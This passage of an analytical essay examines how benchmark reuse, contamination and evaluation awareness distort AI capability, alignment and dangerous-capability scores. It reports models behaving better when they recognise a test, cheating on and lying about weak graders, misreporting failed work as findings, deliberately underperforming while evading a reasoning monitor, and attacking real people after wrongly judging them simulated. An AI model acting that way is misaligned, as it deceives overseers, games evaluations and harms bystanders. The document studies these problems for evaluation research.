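Marking the leaked items wrong lowers ERNIE's score by 16.6 points and that of DeepSeek's model by 1.5. ERNIE falls from first place to last, and Tencent's model rises from third to first. But this adjustment is severe, because a model may be able to answer a leaked question without remembering it. ERNIE's score on OpenBookQA drops from 98.6% to 14.2% because it reproduced 427 of the 500 items, even though it got 71 of the other 73 right (97%).

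If we drop the leaked items instead, ERNIE loses only about one point and stays in first place. Most of the effect comes from a few benchmarks. On GPQA, ERNIE scored 76% on the leaked items and 50% on the rest, and on GSM8K it scored 92% and about 86%. As with the copied series in the UCR archive, the share of leaked items poorly predicts how much they raise the score.

One point is probably too low, however, because a model can train on an item without reproducing it word for word. Such items are counted as clean and raise the model's score on that group. For GPQA, ERNIE's output contained 45% of the questions but only 35% of the complete items. If a matching question counts as a leak, marking leaked items wrong lowers ERNIE's score by 24.2 points on average.

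The strict rule can also produce false alarms. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model given one can often write the other without having trained on it. Each of the four models matched 13% to 14% of WinoGrande's items, and these matches account for over a third of the points that DeepSeek's and Tencent's models lost.

ERNIE's training data almost certainly included test items, but it is uncertain how much they raised its average score and where it should rank. None of this is evidence of adaptive reuse.

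### New and modified questions

Testing a model on new questions is one way to separate memory from ability. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues created GSM1k, a new set of grade-school maths problems in the style of GSM8K, and looked for drops in accuracy. As in the vision replications, a drop could also mean that the new questions are harder. Still, GSM1k would be a useful check on ERNIE's 91% on GSM8K, as long as the GSM1k questions have stayed out of ERNIE's training data.

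Another approach is to change familiar tasks. In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which modifies 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. A modified task might require lowercase filenames or start from different code, and its reference solution and tests change to match. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop in points |
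|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |

These drops are large, but the comparison has no control for difficulty. An extra requirement gives an agent another way to fail, even if it has never seen the original task. Scores from models released before DeepSWE would help, because their developers could not have tuned them to it.

Qin and colleagues see the drops as a sign of what they call benchmaxxing, where developers optimise for a benchmark without training on its test items. They might write training examples similar to the test items or tune the model to the expected answer format. This is adaptive reuse if developers keep the changes that raise the benchmark score. But contamination or harder tasks could also explain the drops. Kimi kept its lead, as most of the better vision models did, though two models are too few to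 establish a pattern.

The evidence of contamination is more specific for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker studied it on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that uses hidden tests to check an agent's work. In 23% of its attempts, the model treated rules found only in the hidden tests as part of its instructions. It kept applying such a rule even when the task file contradicted it. The previous version, Kimi K3, never mentioned a hidden rule.

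Qin and colleagues repeated the check on Terminal-Bench 4.0, using an automatic judge to find hidden rules in the agents' reasoning. The judge flagged 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 for the older Kimi K3. When they separately prompted the models to list their instructions, the judge flagged 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 for K3.

One of those tasks is to write a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although none of them appear in the task. A musician might guess conventional ranges, so this is weaker evidence than the model sticking to a rule that contradicts the task.

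### Choosing which score to publish

Developers can also exploit the best-of-20 effect by publishing only their best variant's score. There is direct evidence that companies could do this on Arena, where users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Arena let some developers test variants privately and withhold the scores. Between January and March 2025, the study found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rises to 43 when Arena's vision leaderboard is included. The study found no private models from academic laboratories.

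They could not see the private scores, so they ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Publishing only the better score would have gained the model four places through luck alone.

The margins of error on these two scores were about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points. The best-of-k formula then gives an expected excess of about 6 points for the better of two equal variants and 20 points for the best of 27. This excess should shrink if the chosen variant stays on the leaderboard and collects new votes.

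Real variants also differ in quality. The researchers submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may be a real difference in quality. The simulated gain of 50 points from 20 variants also reflects such differences, and its size is uncertain because another passage of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants.

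Private testing is the clearest case of test-score selection in current language models, even though Arena's prompts keep changing. It is a mild form of adaptive reuse if developers only pick the best finished variant, and a stronger form if they use the scores to design the next one. The audit shows that private testing was common at a few companies, but it does not show how much of any published score came from luck.

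Because access is unequal, private testing is more likely to distort the ranking. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, tuning only one model on the test set had the same effect. Several of the Arena researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the outcome. But the experiment with identical copies is simple enough for others to repeat.

Arena also supplies developers with prompts they can use for training. In a controlled experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. The model became better at the kind of prompt the benchmark contains, which may or may not be what its users need. This gain did not come from contamination if the training mixture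 excluded the test prompts.

### Equal on an index, unequal at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of that index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared them on tasks from Epoch's own work, which Epoch graded by hand. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

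The percentages are the share of requirements that the work met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An employee who made this mistake would have to redo the work, however good the rest of it was.

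Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how much useful work AI systems can do. Benchmarks often compare new systems with old ones instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. Only the last reason involves overfitting. The 17-point gap could mean that OpenAI tuned its model to the benchmarks more heavily than Anthropic did, but there are simpler explanations.

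A single index can hide different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down the index for the previous versions of the two models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 164 to 167 in software engineering. Two models with equal totals can therefore perform quite differently on work that depends more on one skill than another.

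Another reason for caution is that the October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the gap between two models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points. A 17-point gap would probably still be real, but its size would be quite uncertain.

Results on another new benchmark also count against overfitting as the main explanation. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested recent models on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. GDPx appeared only in November 2026, so developers had little time to tune models to it. If Astra owed its place on Epoch's index mainly to overfitting, we would expect it to fall behind on GDPx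 too. Epoch's result is better evidence that the index and Epoch's daily work require different abilities.

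## What reuse does to static alignment tests

Epoch's index and the UCR archive measure what a model can do, whereas an alignment test measures whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by refusing to help with a crime or by reporting its own mistakes. Many alignment tests are static, meaning their items stay the same from one model to the next, so developers can reuse them as time series researchers reuse the UCR archive. An inflated score makes a model look safer than it is. Even a small inflation matters, because a rise from 97% to 99% cuts the reported failure rate by two thirds.

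### How a test comes to steer training

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which testing and training became linked. When staff began using a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. It then used these failures both to build new tests and to improve the alignment of such models. This is sensible, but it means that the tests and the training draw on the same failures. A later model that passes the new tests has probably stopped failing in those particular ways, but its passing is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

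Public suites can also influence training. A developer runs the suite on a candidate model, looks at the prompts that drew harmful answers, adds similar examples to the training data, and runs the suite again. The release report gives the final score, and the developer repeats the process with the next model. Outsiders can rarely tell how often this happens.

The size of the inflation depends on what the developer does with the scores. Simply picking the best of several finished models adds little on a large suite. AIR-Bench 2024, a set of harmful requests based on government and company policies, has 5,694 prompts. If 20 models each had a true score of 80%, the highest score would be about one point too high. If the 20 models each had a true score of 90%, the highest would be about three points too high on HarmBench, which has 400 prompts, and nearly six on SimpleSafetyTest, which has 100.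 As before, these figures assume independent errors, so they are probably too high.

Training on similar prompts can add much more. In the Arena experiment described earlier, fine-tuning on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test built from similar prompts, with little improvement elsewhere. Refusal may be especially easy to train this narrowly, because every item in a pure refusal test has the same right answer. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, but developers would notice that it was useless. They might not notice a model that had learned to refuse only requests worded like the ones in the test.

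Models already score near the maximum on some suites. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on Anthropic Red Team, a set of hostile conversations that people wrote for a 2022 study. On HarmBench, 19 of 77 models scored above 95%, and on AIR-Bench 2024, none of 82 did. The high scores could mean that models now handle those requests well, or that developers have trained towards them. Scores on the same items can't distinguish between the two explanations.

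Claims based on these scores can also go beyond what was tested. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's announcements called Astra the most aligned model in the world, while its system card claimed only that Astra scored higher on a test than another OpenAI model, Sol. OpenAI is more careful about the test prompts it published for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It acknowledges that the set is small for the document's scope and covers simple everyday situations instead of trick questions.

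### Old and new prompts on AIR-BENCH

Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) is the closest thing to a replication study of an alignment test. It regenerated the prompts of AIR-Bench 2024 and tested 14 models on both versions. For each of 335 kinds of harm, one language model wrote candidate requests in the voice of a randomly chosen persona, and a second model criticised them. The first model also graded the answers to both the old and new prompts, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

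On English prompts, the average score fell by 0.06. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both versions, but Naphade attributes their perfect scores on the new prompts entirely to a filter that blocked every request before it reached the model. Their results therefore do not measure how the models themselves behave. The other twelve models lost an average of 0.07.

| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Change | Rank, old → new |
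|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 | 1 → 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 | 2 → 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 3 → 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 | 4 → 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | −0.09 | 5 → 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 | 6 → 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.63 | −0.05 | 7 → 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 8 → 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 | 9 → 5 |
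| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | −0.14 | 10 → 11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 | 11 → 9 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 12 → 12 |

The correlation between the two rankings is 0.69. Much of that comes from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large, which are at opposite ends, far from the other ten models. Among those ten, the correlation is only 0.45.

The vision results were much more orderly. The models that changed places on the new CIFAR-10 images had scored within about a point of each other on the old ones. Kimi K2 led Llama 3.3 70B by 0.20 on the old AIR-BENCH prompts and trailed it by 0.02 on the new ones. The contrast is even clearer on the probit scale, where seven CIFAR-10 models all fell by 0.42 to 0.47. The twelve AIR-BENCH models ranged from a rise of 0.08 to a fall of 0.57, so the new prompts were much harder for some models and no harder for others. The probit comparison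 is rough, however, because some answers earned half marks.

Chance explains part of the reshuffling. With 670 new English prompts, the standard error of a score is at most about 0.02, and six of the models scored between 0.61 and 0.67, so their order is uncertain. But the drops for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 are roughly ten times that, and much larger than the one point or so that picking the best of 20 models would add on a suite of this size. The developers may have trained these two models on prompts like the old ones, or the new prompts may exploit a weakness that the old ones did not test.

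The release dates offer a partial check for overfitting. Llama 3 8B came out in April 2024, three months before AIR-Bench 2024, so Meta could not have tuned it to the benchmark. Its score still fell by 0.09, more than the average. New prompts can therefore lower a score by that much without any overfitting to the old ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 came out long after the benchmark, so their developers had plenty of time to tune to it, yet their scores barely changed.

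Naphade's results cannot be interpreted unambiguously because Naphade wanted to modernise the benchmark, not reproduce it. Recht and colleagues, by contrast, copied the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Naphade made the requests more realistic, removed words such as "fictional", and added 21 kinds of harm taken from recent laws and policies. Half of the new prompts also begin with an appeal to authority meant to persuade the model to comply.

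The 21 additions make up about 6% of the categories, so even if Kimi K2 had complied with every one of those requests, they would have lowered its score by only 0.05. The appeal to authority could have had a much larger effect. If it lowered the score by 0.38 on the half of the prompts that contain it, it would explain the whole drop. Separate scores for prompts with and without the appeal would show whether it did, but Naphade reports only combined scores.

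Naphade also concludes that the largest drops were concentrated among the most compliant models. This is true when models are ranked by their new scores, but a large drop itself makes a model look more compliant in that ranking. On the old prompts, the four models with the largest drops were spread through the ranking, and Kimi K2 had the second-best score of the twelve.

### Guard models on unfamiliar attacks

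Young (2025) reports a much larger drop in a study of guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests before they reach a chatbot. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. The margin of error for the new prompts is about eight points either way, so chance can't explain the difference. Young calls the pattern consistent with severe overfitting and suggests that the guards' training data may have included the public prompts.

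Some guards' scores dropped partly because the mix of prompts changed. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that lets nearly everything through will score much higher on the public set, even if it is equally bad at spotting harmful requests in both. The last column of this table removes that effect, using the published totals and assuming that each guard was as accurate on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

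| Guard model | Accuracy on all prompts, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 91% → 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 85% → 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 83% → 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 50% → 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 22% → 19% |

The 26-point gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B nearly disappears, but the gap for Qwen3Guard does not. Something about the new harmful prompts therefore made them much harder for the three strongest guards to catch.

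Overfitting is one possible explanation, but the new prompts also differed in kind. A typical public prompt is an outright request for a script that hijacks someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, a person claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to the company's vendor database. The second request might be an attack or an ordinary question from a supplier, so it would be harder to classify for a guard that had seen neither prompt before. Young designed the new prompts around attacks that seemed likely to succeed, and acknowledges both this bias and that the gap may reflect a change in the type of prompt.

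The results by category suggest that prompt type mattered a great deal. The ten guards together were wrong on 97% of the new attacks framed as corporate business. They were also wrong on 57% of the jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) in one public collection and 55% in another. If memorised public prompts were the main reason for good scores, these attacks should have been easy too. The guards did well mainly on JailbreakBench, whose requests are short and openly harmful, with error rates of 9% to 28% depending on the category.

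To isolate overfitting, someone would have to write new prompts in the blunt style of JailbreakBench. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of those, its problem would be detecting disguised requests in general. If it caught far fewer, that would be good evidence that it had learned the public prompts. Either way, its 91% is a poor guide to how it would handle an attacker whose prompts don't resemble those in the public datasets.

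### The same cases in disguise

Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment*, kept the underlying cases fixed and changed how they were told. They took 100 records of AI agents doing something unsafe from R-Judge, a 2024 benchmark in which a model reads such a record and decides whether the agent behaved safely. A language model then rewrote each case in three ways:

- **Hidden risk.** Technical language makes the harmful action sound routine, so that stealing passwords might become a credential backup.
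- **Ambiguous context.** The rewritten record supplies a plausible but incomplete excuse for the action.
- **Pressure to take a shortcut.** The record adds urgency, a senior person's approval or similar cues.

Zhang and Zhu mixed each set with the same 100 safe cases and tested six models. They scored each model from 0 to 100 by F1, which here combines the share of unsafe cases the model caught with the share of its flagged cases that were unsafe. All six models did worse on the hidden-risk versions, by between 9 and 23 points, and the average fell from 60 to 44. The average hardly changed on the other two sets, at 60 for ambiguous context and 58 for shortcuts, though DeepSeek-V3 improved by 18 points on the shortcut cases.

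The original test therefore overstated how well these models recognise unstated danger. Zhang and Zhu made the rewrites harder on purpose, and a panel of three language models voted on each one partly by how challenging it was, so this result isn't evidence of adaptive overfitting, and they don't claim it is. A control set that reworded the cases but kept the danger equally obvious would have shown whether the models were relying on familiar wording.

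The models' ranking held up better than their scores. On the hidden-risk cases, the six models kept their original order except that the top two swapped places. On the shortcut cases, the new order was almost unrelated to the original one. With only six models, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a ranking on an alignment test can carry over to one kind of harder case and not to another.

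### When a model recognises the test

Alignment tests have a further problem that image benchmarks do not, because a language model, unlike an image classifier, can detect a test and behave differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines evaluation awareness as the ability of AI systems to detect when someone is testing them.

The ability to recognize a test is now common among AI models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Researchers can often spot evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but that may get harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports signs from the institute's pre-release testing that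 AI systems are losing several of the properties that let people monitor them.

Fresh test items don't solve this if they still look like a test. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the test items, behaves well on a share g of those, and behaves well on a share u of the rest. Its expected score is

rg + (1 − r)u

Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts as tests, behaves well on 99% of those, and behaves well on 90% of the rest. It would score 98.1%. In ordinary use, if it never suspected a test, it would behave badly 10% of the time, compared with 1.9% on the test. A replication study using new prompts in the same style would produce the same score and find no sign of overfitting. However, a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

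Several experiments show that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, trained the models o3 and o4-mini not to pursue goals covertly. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought...*, the training reduced deceptive behaviour from about 13% to 0.4%. The models often recognised the tests in their written reasoning, and the researchers showed that this recognition lowered the rate of deception. Some of the improvement may therefore be good behaviour that appears only during tests. A developer who kept whichever training method gave the lowest rate could end up selecting for that behaviour.

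Anthropic looked for the same effect inside one of its models by suppressing an internal signal that distinguishes tests from conversations. The model's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour. Suppressing other signals, including random controls, had much smaller effects. Even with the signal suppressed, the model behaved better than an earlier one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so only part of its good score depended on recognising the test.

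*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These figures come from one task, which peralice picked because a similar change had been revealing before, and peralice describes the results as very tentative.

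The same post shows how this could mislead someone comparing models. On a set of tasks built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed grader, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5. If that is right, the threefold difference on the purpose-built tasks reflects how recognisable those tasks were.

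Evaluation awareness can make a model look less safe as well as safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, an OpenAI study by Hsu and Arnesen (2026), compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. When the researchers told a model only that it was in an evaluation, its performance didn't change significantly. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions. For example, an agent that thinks it is in a test of persistence might push past a restriction that it would respect in real use.

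A model can also be wrong about whether it is being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

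Since the error can go in either direction, no fixed correction to a test score will remove it. Developers need to compare test results with behaviour in real use, and Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the difference directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three approaches: static tests, monitoring models during training and use, and having auditors search for failures.

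## What reuse does to dangerous-capability suites

A dangerous-capability evaluation, unlike an alignment test, measures what a model could do if someone misused it or it acted on its own, such as help make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. Researchers use the UCR archive and ImageNet mainly to rank methods. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the goal of capability assessments as determining whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. Developers use the yes-or-no answer to decide on safeguards and releases.

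The best evidence that benchmarks remain useful after repeated reuse is about rankings, so it doesn't validate a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it scores at least 31%, and reuse adds four points to every score. A model with a population accuracy of 28% scores 32%, and one with 33% scores 37%. The ranking and the five-point gap are both correct, but the first model is wrongly classed as dangerous. If something lowered every score by four points instead, the second model would score 29% and be wrongly classed as not dangerous. A threshold decision requires accurate scores, and the vision replications reproduced scores less well than rankings. On ImageNet, scores fell by 11 to 14 points on new photographs, while the models stayed in nearly the same order.

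### The thresholds in use

Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a table that pairs capability thresholds with the protections they would call for. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's April 2026 update, defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra mitigations. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds an emerging consensus on "non-expert uplift", meaning that a model gives non-experts specialised help they would otherwise lack.

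A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. No fixed set of questions can measure that directly, so developers use proxies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four. For three of them, the cutoff is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The fourth tests tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing the work, and its cutoff is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

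| Suite | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

These thresholds are uncertain. Only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench, so its 80th percentile depends on the best two or three. A score on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions has a standard error of about 5 points near the threshold. The frameworks behind such thresholds are also often vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

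Developers use judgment when applying the thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, some evaluations can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. When OpenAI can't rule a threshold out, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it. According to the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI applied its High safeguards in biology without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced stricter controls on Astra because the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level above High.

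Under this approach, a developer can go without the extra safeguards if its model scores low, so an error that lowers a score is usually more dangerous than one that raises it.

### Leaked items and false alarms

If a model has trained on a suite's items, or on many similar ones, its score will overstate what it can do on new problems. The developer may then restrict the model unnecessarily.

Astra's result on ExploitBench could have been such a false alarm. The benchmark asks a model to turn 41 known vulnerabilities in a web browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of these vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that to take control of the program.

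OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the follow-up test, which used 20 vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still succeeded much more often than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, where it built working exploits from previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, so the concern raised by the original score was justified even if the score was inflated.

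Twenty items from a single piece of software give only a rough estimate of a success rate. But a few confirmed discoveries are much better evidence than a success rate on known vulnerabilities that a model can find unknown ones.

Memorised answers can still add to risk, because a model that has memorised the solution to a laboratory problem can pass it on to a novice. The score is misleading when the developer uses it to judge how well the model would do on problems it has not memorised, or when the threshold concerns discovering something new, as the Critical cyber threshold does.

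False alarms also cause problems. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. But when contamination is suspected, a developer under pressure to release a model could dismiss a true alarm as the result of leaked items. Testing the model on fresh items can help show whether an alarm is real.

### Lower scores that hide what remains

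Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge by filtering it out of the training data, or by "unlearning", which means modifying a finished model so that it loses selected knowledge. They then need to test whether this worked. If they keep adjusting the method until the test score falls, they are overfitting to the test, and the model can look safer than it is.

WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, is open to this problem because the same questions can both guide the removal of that knowledge and measure whether the removal succeeded. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) note in *BioTIER* that WMDP's biology questions are a widely adopted proxy for the ability to assist misuse and have also served as a target for unlearning.

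Suppose a suite covers 30% of the hazardous topics in a field, and a model answers 70% of questions correctly on every topic. The developer removes knowledge from the model until its score on the suite falls to 30%, but the removal doesn't affect the other topics. The model's accuracy across the whole field is then 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 70, or 58%. The suite score has dropped 40 points, while accuracy across the field has dropped 12.

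Picking the lowest-scoring version of a model biases the measured score downward, just as picking the best of 20 classifiers biases it upward. If 20 versions each have a population accuracy of 40% on a suite the size of TroubleshootingBench, the standard error of each score is about 3.9 points. The lowest of 20 independent scores should then be about 7.3 points too low, at 32.7%. With errors correlated at 0.6, it would be about 35.4%. Both results are below the 36.4% threshold, although every version's population accuracy is above it. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose a model this way.

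Even if removal works across the whole field, it may not last. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) describe a biological model whose developers left hazardous data out of its training. Other researchers later trained the model further, giving it some of the ability it was meant to lack. Chan and colleagues conclude that such filtering is not enough by itself. A low score therefore describes the version the developer tested, not what someone else could turn it into.

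A score can fall even when the model has lost no knowledge. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, its accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The experiment does not show that Astra underperforms on purpose without being told to.

Refusals also lower scores. Astra got 38 of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions right (63%), well below the 80% threshold. If the 16 questions it refused count as correct, as OpenAI counts them, its score rises to 90%. If they are left out, its score is 38 of 44, or 86%. Both figures are above the threshold, so a developer who reported only the raw score would have ruled out a capability that the model may well have. Safety training caused the low score, and a user who got around that training might still reach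 the knowledge.

### When every model passes

A suite that every new model passes can no longer rule anything out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for attacks on a model that also explains why saturated suites lose their value. Let q₁ be the probability that a dangerous model scores above the threshold and q₀ the probability that a harmless one does. A score below the threshold multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

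(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

If a dangerous model scores high with probability q₁ = 0.9 and a harmless one with probability q₀ = 0.1, a low score cuts the odds that a model is dangerous ninefold. As models improve, more harmless ones score high too. If q₀ rose to 0.85, low scores would be rare and would cut the odds by only a third. A high score would multiply the odds by 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence.

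Several biology suites appear to have reached this stage. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on designing DNA fragments, getting past DNA suppliers' order checks, and programming a laboratory robot. Major developers have reported results on these tasks in their model cards. Every model that answered beat the median human expert on every task, and some got perfect scores on the fragment and robot tasks. Each task has at most ten variations, which leaves little room to distinguish stronger models. Three of the newest models refused the supplier-check task every time, so they have no score on it to interpret.

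Passing these suites is also weak evidence of real danger. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. Marshall and colleagues point out that the study had limited power to detect a difference because so many people failed in both groups. By contrast, another study found that novices with a language model were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. As with the pig datasets, the benchmark task differs from the real one, so a model can reach the maximum score on a suite of written questions while its effect on laboratory work remains uncertain.

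Once a suite is saturated, developers have to rely on precaution or judgement. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

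OpenAI has retired two saturated cybersecurity tests and is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge questions and TroubleshootingBench. For the Critical threshold in biology, it has introduced three new tests based on unpublished laboratory data. Astra scored below the threshold on all three, so in principle these tests are informative. On one, which asks a model to predict how mutations change a protein's function, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set the thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes setting them as difficult. A new test leaves more room for scores to rise, but nobody yet knows well what a given score on it means.

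### Why secrecy is a partial defence

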